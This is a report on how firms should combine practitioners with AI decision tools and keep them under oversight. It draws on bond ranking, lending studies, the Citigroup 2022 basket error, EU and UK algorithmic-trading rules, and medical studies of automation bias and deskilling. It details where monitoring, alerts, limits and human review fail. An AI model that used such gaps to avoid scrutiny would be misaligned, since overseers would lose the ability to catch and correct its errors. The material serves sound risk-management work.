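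But no analyst in this comparison worked with the AI. The model chose how much weight to give each analyst's forecast, and the analysts had no say in the result. The study is therefore good evidence for using practitioners' forecasts as an input, but little evidence for letting practitioners adjust a tool's output. In a part of the study that comes closer to real teamwork, analysts improved relative to the AI when new data, such as satellite pictures of shop car parks, became available for companies they covered. The improvement was especially marked at brokers that had hired people with AI skills. However, the AI did not have the satellite data, so the comparison was uneven. The forecasts also end in 2018, before language models could read a company's reports and discuss its research staff.

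### Lenders with the final say

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested the effect of letting people adjust an AI tool's recommendations. The experiment involved a company that uses a neural network to recommend credit limits to suppliers, who deliver goods to business customers and wait to be paid. A random half of 428 suppliers received a slider that let them raise or lower each recommended limit based on what they knew. Their customers' credit risk then fell more, and those customers' future orders rose more, than in the group without a slider.

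An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), reports that the slider reduced credit risk only among private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For all other customers, suppliers with a slider did no better than those without. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with a slider took on worse risks but won more orders. Suppliers without a slider could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares different degrees of human discretion rather than a person with a machine.

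A Chinese company that lends to small businesses let an AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then hired loan officers to work with it because the AI was rejecting too many applicants under a new cap on interest rates. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on each loan the officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned. The officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, but their mistakes cost more than their successes gained, and on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The study leaves out applications that the officers refused, where they may have prevented losses.

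The officers talked to each applicant for about half an hour. Profit was higher when their notes contained facts that a database would lack, such as whether relatives would help repay or why someone was suing the business. It was lower when the application was complicated or the officer was tired.

In a randomised experiment in car lending, loans chosen by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those chosen by people and had 6.8% fewer defaults (*Rise of the Machines*). People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

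A case can be hard because there is too much information or too little, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the slider experiment, where people were most useful with the customers who were hardest for the model to assess. An algorithm is better than people at weighing twenty figures about a car buyer, but a supplier who has dealt with a small company for years knows things that appear in no database. When practitioners say that a firm needs them for the difficult cases, the firm should ask which kind of difficulty they mean.

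### Which adjustments are worth making

Planners at companies that make or sell goods have adjusted computer forecasts for decades. Software predicts next month's sales of each product, and planners change the number if they know of something unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

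A likely reason is that a planner who cuts a forecast by half has usually heard something definite, such as that a big customer has left, while one who adds 3% may just feel that the number is low. A later and less encouraging study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts and found that planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. These planners were also adjusting weak forecasts, since the usual software used a simple method based only on a product's past sales, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) describe in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*.

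This complicates the lesson from the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people accepted a model more readily if they could adjust it slightly. Small adjustments may be worth accepting to get people to use a tool at all. Once people use it, the firm should discourage small adjustments but still allow large ones. For the bond tool, it could accept a change only if the fact behind it would move the bond a long way up or down the list.

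### What happens as AI improves

As AI improves, the tool outperforms the person on more decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people have repeatedly made such decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

Medical diagnosis may already be in that group. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests, and the need to decide what to ask next used to be one of the better arguments for keeping a person involved. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On the study's more typical emergency cases, the figures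 were 80% and 47%.

Suppose a doctor and an AI with the second pair of scores each diagnose 100 patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor will be right and the AI wrong about 9 times (20 × 0.47), while the AI will be right and the doctor wrong about 42 times (80 × 0.53). The doctor can improve on the AI only by correcting some of those 9 errors without overruling too many of the 42 correct answers. If the same patients tend to confuse both of them, the doctor will have fewer than 9 errors to correct. Simulated cases favour the AI in one respect, because they contain only facts that somebody wrote down, whereas a real patient may tell the doctor something that isn't in the record, such as that they stopped taking their tablets a month ago.

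AI does less well on work without a single right answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model decide when it needs a person's help.

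Equity research shows a similar gap. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), professional analysts' reports scored 3.73 out of 4 for depth, while AI research agents mostly produced reports of "fair" quality, or about 2. However, a deep, well-argued report can still contain a bad forecast, and a fund that relies on it can lose money.

Even when a tool forecasts much better than an analyst, the analyst may be valuable on rare occasions. With a tool error of 4, the formula gave the analyst a weight of 1%, but it applied that same weight to every bond. Suppose the tool is off by 30 points on one bond in a hundred because it lacks a decisive fact, and by only about 2.7 on the rest. Its overall error is still 4. If the analyst forecasts that one bond, with the usual error of 12, and leaves the other 99 to the tool, the overall error falls to about 2.9, whereas giving the analyst a 1% weight on every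 bond would barely reduce it.

The analyst has to find the right bond, and people tend to see more exceptions than there are. In this example, if the analyst wrongly overrides the tool on five ordinary bonds for each real exception, the fund is still slightly better off than with the tool alone, but with six it is worse off. As the tool improves, each unnecessary override costs more, so the analyst has to become more selective.

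### Funds without a manager

Some firms, including Tal Schwartz's company Ai Funds, have concluded that AI should make decisions without a person. Ai Funds launched its AI-managed fund of American shares in summer 2026. According to The Daily Upside, Schwartz expects such funds to become as normal as index funds, which also began as a contrarian idea. Schwartz presents AI management as a third kind of investing, alongside index funds, which are cheap and track the market, and funds with human managers, which try to beat the market and get very mixed results.

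Others expect people to stay in charge. Don Cody, who runs a small asset manager, told The Daily Upside that AI changes the hours he spends on research but not his investment judgement. AI can produce a hundred strategies in a day, he argues, but can't identify which will survive conditions that nobody has seen yet. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Senior bond traders at a 2026 conference said that obligations to clients must limit AI's role (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI's promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*). Eden Simmer, who heads share trading at the fund manager Pimco, said that in very volatile markets "you shut the machine off and you go to the human" (The TRADE, *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world,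 experts say*).

All these people have a commercial or personal interest in being right. The stock-analyst study gives Cody and Simmer some support, since analysts did better when an industry was in trouble. But it compared twelve-month forecasts, and a trader in a falling market has only minutes to decide. Nobody quoted here offers figures showing that people trade better than machines under that pressure.

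AI models trading alone have a poor public record so far. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a contest in which eight leading models each received $10,000 to trade American technology shares for two weeks, in four rounds. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. The organiser said the models mistime their trades, get the sizes wrong and trade too often. Across 11 contests of this kind, the typical model made money in only two.

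Two weeks is far too short to measure skill, and most human-managed funds also lag the market. The models in the contest had little of the data and software that a firm would build around them, and models can do better with more support. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models' predictions could beat the market, and that they improved when people supplied an analytical framework and repeatedly checked the output. Most of that improvement may have come from the framework, which weakens the evidence for human checking.

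An investor can't settle the matter by watching the new funds for a year or two. Suppose a fund truly beats the market by 2 percentage points a year, and its yearly results have a standard deviation of 6 points. The uncertainty in its average result is 6 points divided by the square root of the number of years, so it takes 36 years for the 2-point advantage to be twice the uncertainty. The same is true of human managers, which is partly why the industry has argued for so long about whether they have any skill. Comparing individual forecasts, as Cao and colleagues did, gives an answer much sooner.

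### Which jobs are left for practitioners

A more accurate tool takes over the routine part of forecasting. If the bond tool has a much smaller error than the analysts and reads the same documents, the fund gains little from having them weigh those documents again, and it loses accuracy if they keep adjusting the tool's ranking or averaging it with their own. This applies even to experienced analysts, since the bankers in the German study were experienced too.

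Someone still has to decide what the tool is for. The suppliers with sliders accepted riskier customers and won more orders. Under a model trained only to predict late payment, accepting those customers would count as a mistake. Whether the orders were worth the risk depends on what the business wants. The bond fund faces the same kind of choice when it decides how much it is willing to lose in a bad year, or whether to hold bonds it could not sell quickly. These decisions belong to the managers and their clients, who can make most of them in advance by setting targets and limits, instead of bond by bond.

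Practitioners can also keep supplying facts that nobody has recorded. Evidence from lending suggests that their discretion helps when it draws on such facts, and evidence from stock analysts suggests that the model should often decide how much weight to give what they report. A trader who hears that a dealer is about to sell a large holding could enter that in the tool before the morning's ranking, and change the ranking by hand only if the tool can't use it. This job will shrink as firms record more of their conversations, but companies will keep doing things that have no precedent in the data.

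Finally, clients want a person to talk to. In the second half of the German study, Yang and colleagues gave the bank's customers advice on the same loans, either from the AI alone or from a banker working with it. Customers followed the banker's version more closely, especially on risky loans, and were better off as a result. A follow-up experiment showed that this was mainly because of emotional trust, and not because customers thought the banker had made the advice more accurate. The banker had not improved its accuracy, and the same trust would make customers follow bad advice. A manager who presents the tool's decisions to a pension fund therefore needs to know its record well enough to say when the client shouldn't rely on it.

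## What should be monitored once a tool is in use, and by whom?

A tool can pass every test before launch and still become unreliable, so someone has to keep checking it. Five kinds of signal are useful, and different people are good at reading them. For the bond tool, the firm might divide the work like this:

| Signal | When it appears | Who is best placed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Results against forecasts | After six months, and reliably only after years | The independent risk function |
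| Changes in inputs | The same day | Developers detect them; traders and analysts say whether they matter |
| Overrides | The same day, with results after six months | The risk function scores them; managers and analysts explain them |
| Complaints and near misses | The same day, if people report them | Practitioners report them; someone outside the desk looks for patterns |
| Breaches of limits | Within seconds | The trader in charge and the risk function, separately |

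Practitioners are usually best placed to interpret monitoring signals, but someone else should track results and overrides, because these reflect the practitioners' own performance as well as the tool's.

### Why results are slow

The obvious check is whether the tool's forecasts come true, but this takes a surprisingly long time. Suppose the tool says which of two bonds will do better over the next six months. A useless tool would be right 50% of the time, while one that was right 55% of the time could be very profitable. To tell them apart, the firm needs about this many independent calls:

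n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a test for hit rates above or below 50%. The 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 55%. A desk that makes three such calls a week would need five years to make enough of them, plus six months for the last results to come in.

The calls have to be independent, so ranking 2,000 bonds every morning doesn't solve the problem. If the tool favours banks and banks have a bad year, it will be wrong about dozens of bonds for the same reason. If ρ is the correlation between being right about one bond and being right about another, 2,000 calls count as only 2,000 / (1 + 1,999ρ) independent ones, or about 20 when ρ is 0.05. A year has only two separate six-month periods, so the firm would collect about 40 independent calls a year and need almost 20 years to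 reach 780. If ρ is 0.005, it would need just over two years.

A collapse in the hit rate shows up sooner, because it takes only about 85 independent calls to tell a rate of 35% from one of 50%. Analysts can also get an early hint from the tool's explanations, which often contain claims they can check against the next quarterly report, such as that a company's debt is falling. A run of wrong claims is a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't prove that the ranking is bad.

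### Changes in the inputs

Since results are slow, firms also watch for drift in the inputs. A common measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index. The developers sort the cases from the original test into groups, then compare the share of cases in each group then (e) with the share now (a):

index = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose they divided the bonds into four equal groups by spread, the extra yield over a government bond. A year later, they use the same boundaries, and the groups are no longer equal.

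| Spread | At testing | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln(1.6) = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(1.2) = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011 |
| Widest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln(0.4) = 0.137 |

The index is the total, about 0.23. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything above 0.25 is a major shift. These thresholds aren't based on how much a shift of a given size harms forecasts, and they don't depend on the number of cases. If nothing has changed and each sample contains 50 independent cases, an index calculated over four groups will still exceed 0.25 about one time in ten. With 2,000 cases in each sample, even an index of 0.01 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

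The index also doesn't show the direction of a change. If the shares had become 10, 20, 30 and 40%, with most bonds now in the groups with wide spreads, it would still be 0.23. In the first case investors are calm and perhaps careless, while in the second they are frightened. The shares may also have changed because the data supplier added several hundred safe bonds to its list, or because the riskiest companies defaulted and dropped out.

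A trader can usually tell why spreads have narrowed and whether it matters for the forecasts. If investors are buying everything, a narrow spread is now weak evidence that a company is safe, and a model that relies on it may be less accurate. The developers can then check whether the tool's recent errors are larger on bonds with narrow spreads. If the supplier has merely added safe bonds to the data, the developers may only need to recalculate the baseline.

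Traders should also be able to report a problem when the index is low. Suppose interest rates double while companies' debts stay the same. An index calculated on debt would be close to zero, but companies that could easily afford their interest payments last year may now struggle to make them.

Sometimes a tool's answers change because the tool has changed, not the market. To tell the difference, the firm can save fifty past cases and run them through the tool every morning. If the same inputs produce different answers, someone has altered the tool. The firm should compare the answers with those from the version it approved. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), warns in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that compares each version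 only with the previous one may never see a large difference.

### Keeping an override log

Overrides show where practitioners think the tool is wrong, and a log lets the firm check whether they were right. Each entry should give the date, the tool's advice, what the manager did instead, the size of the trade and the reason. The manager has to write the reason when overriding the tool, because it is easy to think of a good one after seeing the result. "Private equity owner can move the main brand out of bondholders' reach" is a useful reason. "Not comfortable" is less useful, but the firm should accept it, because requiring a fact will encourage people to invent one.

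Six months later, the risk function works out what the override was worth:

value of override = return on what the manager did − return on the tool's advice

The returns on the manager's choice and the tool's recommendation should both be calculated after trading costs and on the same amount of money. Suppose the tool recommended bond A and the manager bought bond B. If B returned 2.2% and A would have returned 3.0%, the override cost 0.8 percentage points, or $80,000 on a $10 million trade. Because B made money, the manager may still remember the override as a success.

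Investment firms can check their overrides more easily than lenders can. When a loan officer rejects an applicant whom the tool would have accepted, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. But an investment firm can still track the price of a bond that its manager refused to buy. If the bond is rarely traded, that price may be a poor estimate, so the trader should get a dealer's quote on the day of the override and record it.

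After a year, an invented log of 60 overrides might look like this:

| Reason given | Overrides | Average value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact missing from the tool's data | 12 | +1.5 |
| The desk could not trade at the tool's price | 18 | +0.4 |
| A general view of the company or market | 30 | −0.6 |

If the manager had followed the tool in the last 30 cases, the average gain over all 60 would have been 0.42 points instead of 0.12. The positive average from the overrides is therefore not enough reason to leave the manager alone.

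The firm shouldn't change its policy on this evidence yet. If the value of a single override typically varies by 5 points either way, the average for the first group has a standard error of about 1.4 points (5 / √12), so a gain of 1.5 could easily be luck. The firm would need about 45 overrides of that kind for such a gain to be twice its standard error. It can reach that number sooner by using the same categories on every desk and combining several years of records. Until then, the log is mainly useful for identifying questions to investigate. For example, if unrealistic prices are the recorded reason for a third of one desk's overrides, the developers can check the tool's prices straight away.

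The number of overrides is a useful signal too, but an ambiguous one. A sudden rise may mean that the tool has got worse or that a new manager dislikes it. If overrides stop, the tool may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped reading its advice. An override log also omits cases where the manager accepted bad advice. The firm can fill that gap by picking a few bonds at random each week and asking the manager to write down a view before seeing the tool's.

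### Complaints and near misses

A near miss is an error that somebody caught in time or that happened to do little harm. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Several occurred at Citigroup's London trading arm before its much larger error in 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor for the safety of banks and large investment firms, fined the firm and describes the near misses in its *Final Notice* (2024).

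In November 2020, a trader noticed that an order was taking unusually long to complete. The trader and a colleague found that the system was applying price limits that should not have been there. The IT staff had released a change intended for clients' orders, which also affected the firm's own trades, and nobody had told the trading desk. The loss was small. A warning had appeared when the trader sent the order, but traders saw that warning so often that this trader closed it and recognized the problem only from the delay.

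In May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for a single share. By the time staff stopped the orders, there had been more than a million. The firm's own monitors had received no alert because a software bug had switched off the control that would have sent one. A silent alarm may therefore be broken, and the only way to find out is to test it with a fake error from time to time.

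In 2020 the PRA asked trading firms to use their history of incidents and near misses to decide which manual checks to automate first. In January 2022 it told Citigroup that the firm's self-assessment had not mentioned this. For the bond tool, a shared list of incidents and near misses would be enough, as long as someone outside the desk and the development team reads it. One analyst's complaint about a stale price identifies a single mistake, but complaints from four analysts on different desks in the same month probably mean the supplier has a problem. Fewer complaints are a good sign only if people still use the tool and believe someone will act on their reports.

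### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The PRA's notice and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describe in unusual detail what happened at the same firm three months later. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 shares worth $444 billion.

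The trader then checked the value on the screen. The price feed for that field was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1. The field showed minus 58 million, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up now listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. One was meant for baskets worth more than $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing prices it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second pop-up gave the value of the rest as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After the system blocked a few more orders, $189 billion went to an algorithm that would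 sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day.

Two teams should have caught the error. The one that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts, each for an order of more than $25 million. Staff there were busy checking the newswires to find out why European shares were falling. The second team used a monitoring system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

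The trader found the error about 15 minutes after entering the order, while checking a junior colleague's booking in a separate risk system. The trader expected the system to show a bet of about $1.1 billion on a rise in share prices, but it showed a bet of $800 million on a fall, and the figure was growing quickly. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and a major European index had fallen by about 4%. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for this and related failings.

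This failure occurred in an order system and involved no AI adviser. It is also poor evidence that traders make better monitors than risk staff, because the trader who found the error had made it and had clicked through two pop-ups. But the trader, unlike the other teams, had an expected figure to compare with the real one. A bond manager can do the same by writing down the fund's intended exposure to each industry and comparing it every evening with what the fund holds. That would catch a large error in carrying out the tool's advice. It would be less useful for detecting a poor ranking, which might cost the fund a little every month without ever producing a surprising number.

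The weaknesses in Citigroup's limits are more directly relevant to AI tools. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the error. The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. Internal auditors had also found in 2020 that managers in a neighbouring part of the business, which used the same order system, did not monitor traders' overrides of warnings. Any firm could look for the same faults in an afternoon by listing every limit that someone had loosened temporarily, every control that one desk has and another lacks, and every override that nobody reviews.

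### Two monitors for each algorithm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires both the trader in charge of a trading algorithm and the risk management department, or another independent risk function, to monitor the algorithm in real time. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA considers that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge them. Having both monitors makes sense because the trader knows what normal trading looks like and the risk function has less to lose by stopping the algorithm.

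The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and staff must respond in good time. Faster alerts would have helped Citigroup little, because its systems produced the 284 alerts in about six seconds and nobody acted on them. Firms must also have a stop function that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on exchanges. When they change how a system works, they must tell the traders in charge, which Citigroup failed to do in November 2020.

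Every year, the risk function must review the algorithms, the controls and the way the firm approves changes. As part of this review, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. The risk function's report goes to internal audit and then to senior management for approval, and the firm must correct any faults identified.

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The British version, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), has the same requirements for two monitors and a stop function. In October 2025, the FCA reworded the article on the yearly review, mainly to replace references to EU law, and the duty is the same.

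Many AI advisers fall outside the rule. According to ESMA's non-binding briefing, software that only points out an opportunity to a trader does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade. But if software sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, the rule applies even when a person approves every order. The bond tool is outside the rule while it only ranks bonds and the trader arranges each deal by phone. If the developers extend it to fill in the order size, it probably comes within the rule, even though the manager still clicks to approve. For a tool outside the rule, a firm can still use the two-monitor arrangement but replace the five-second alerts with a weekly report on drift and overrides.

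A tool can have two assigned monitors without both being effective. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that use algorithms to trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. But at some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to question how they traded, and at others nobody had written down who was responsible for particular controls. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations to test them, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed them.

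The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) to make sure two of the firms made progress. The review drew on the firms' own assessments and documents, followed by data requests and meetings. It gives no figures for how often the controls stopped an error, so it is better evidence of whether firms have controls than of how well those controls work.

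### When a tool acts many times a minute

A manager who gets one ranking of shares from a tool each morning can examine every trade that follows from it. But if a tool sends 20 share orders a minute, someone approving each order would have three seconds for it. People therefore have to supervise such a tool by setting limits in advance, checking a sample of its decisions and halting it when something goes wrong.

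Limits reduce the damage a tool can do before anyone notices. A tool whose orders are capped at $50,000 each can still trade $1 million a minute by placing 20 of them. If it goes wrong and a person takes 15 minutes to notice, as at Citigroup, it will have traded $15 million. A second limit, requiring a person's permission to trade more than $2 million in total, would stop it after two minutes. The EU regulation requires firms to set limits before launch on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the strategy may build up and the number of markets. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits on value or volume to a whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, since each piece can look harmless.

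Traders should help set these numbers because they know what a normal order looks like in each market, but they shouldn't be able to change them alone. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set hard blocks together. It accepts that traders may override softer warnings, but recommends requiring an active step first, such as re-entering the order details. It also expects firms to count how often each limit triggers. A limit that hasn't triggered for a year may be too loose to stop anything, and traders will soon ignore one that triggers fifty times a day.

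Checking a random sample usually finds common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of the tool's decisions are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are faulty, the chance is about 10%, and a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding one. The firm should therefore also check the largest trades and those closest to a limit. Reviewers make mistakes too, and some firms in the FCA's review had someone re-examine a random selection of the market-abuse alerts that staff had closed.

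Both the trader and the independent monitor should be able to halt the tool without asking anyone, but restarting it should be harder. Under the EU regulation, a trading system must switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. A halt can leave a fund having sold one share but not yet bought its replacement, so the desk needs a plan for finishing such trades by hand and people who still know how to do it. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the order while the algorithm was selling about $100 million of shares a minute, so the firm should also rehearse the halt on an ordinary day.

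## Why do expert overseers miss errors, and what helps?

Experts may let a bad recommendation through even when a firm gives them the tool's output, the authority to reject it and a stop button. They may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, or stop checking because the machine is nearly always right. They may overlook a real alert among false ones, run out of time, or have lost the ability to do the task unaided. These problems need different remedies. Most experiments on these problems come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

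### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst might buy a highly ranked bond after reading a dangerous clause in its contract. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

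Dratsch and colleagues tested for errors of commission in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results:

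| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez points out that no patient depended on these ratings and that tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists might take more care over a real patient. But they might also trust a tool more if it were wrong only once in a hundred cases, and then miss a larger share of its errors.

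Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI's mark and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, so the result is uncertain. Experience may have helped more here than in the mammogram experiment because a mark shows the reader exactly where to look, whereas checking a suggested rating requires judging the whole image again.

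A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers were evidently less careful with images the AI had not marked.

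In one experiment, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert, so people do not appear to be especially gullible about machines. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that experts may also go along with an AI because they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong.

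### Rare errors, frequent alerts and too little time

Even an overseer who doesn't overtrust the tool may find it hard to keep looking for rare errors. If a tool makes one serious mistake in 200 recommendations and an analyst reviews 20 a day, the analyst will meet a mistake about once every two weeks. On the other days, careful checking and no checking give the same result, so the analyst gets little practice at recognising mistakes and little reward for looking.

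Experiments in which a third of the answers are wrong can't show how reviewers behave when errors are rare. How often errors occur may also change how much evidence people need before they object. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for flagging an image if an AI gives them a list with more cancers than usual. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who almost never sees a faulty recommendation may start to need overwhelming evidence before rejecting one.

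Alerts are meant to solve this problem by showing people where to look, but there can easily be too many to investigate. Suppose 10 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are faulty, and a checking program flags 9 of those 10 as well as 10% of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct. A reviewer who has time to investigate 20 of them, chosen at random, will find fewer than two faulty recommendations on average. If developers make the program stricter, so that it flags 7 of the faulty recommendations and 1% of the sound ones, it produces about 17 alerts. The reviewer can then investigate every alert and find all seven flagged faults, which is more than before even though the program detects fewer.

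This helps explain why Citigroup's trader clicked past a long list of warnings, and why hospital staff could find it hard to use Epic's sepsis model, which raises many false alarms. Dismissing most alerts is reasonable when most are false, but people who do it all day will also dismiss some real ones.

Time limits make each of these problems worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice when time was short or tasks were complicated. A manager who has 15 seconds for each recommendation can check that it looks normal but cannot read the bond's contract.

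### Losing a skill through disuse

Overseers need to be able to do the task well enough to recognise a bad answer. If the tool does the task every day, they may lose that ability.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards,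 a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Experts disagree about what caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The falls were largest in the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not correct for the doctors' tiredness.

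Lost skill alone does not easily explain another result from the same study. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But the figure could also be lower because the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each patient.

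Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. None of these differences was statistically significant.

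Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway the researchers had removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on a day without marks, but can return to searching properly. The studies also used different measures of success, so they are only loosely comparable.

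A bond manager is more likely to be in the Polish situation, because the tool will be available most mornings and missing only when it fails or the firm halts it. The manager would then have to work unaided, perhaps in a falling market, with no time to recover old habits.

### The call screeners who departed from faulty scores

Some overseers do notice when a tool is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of facts from official records to score each case from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

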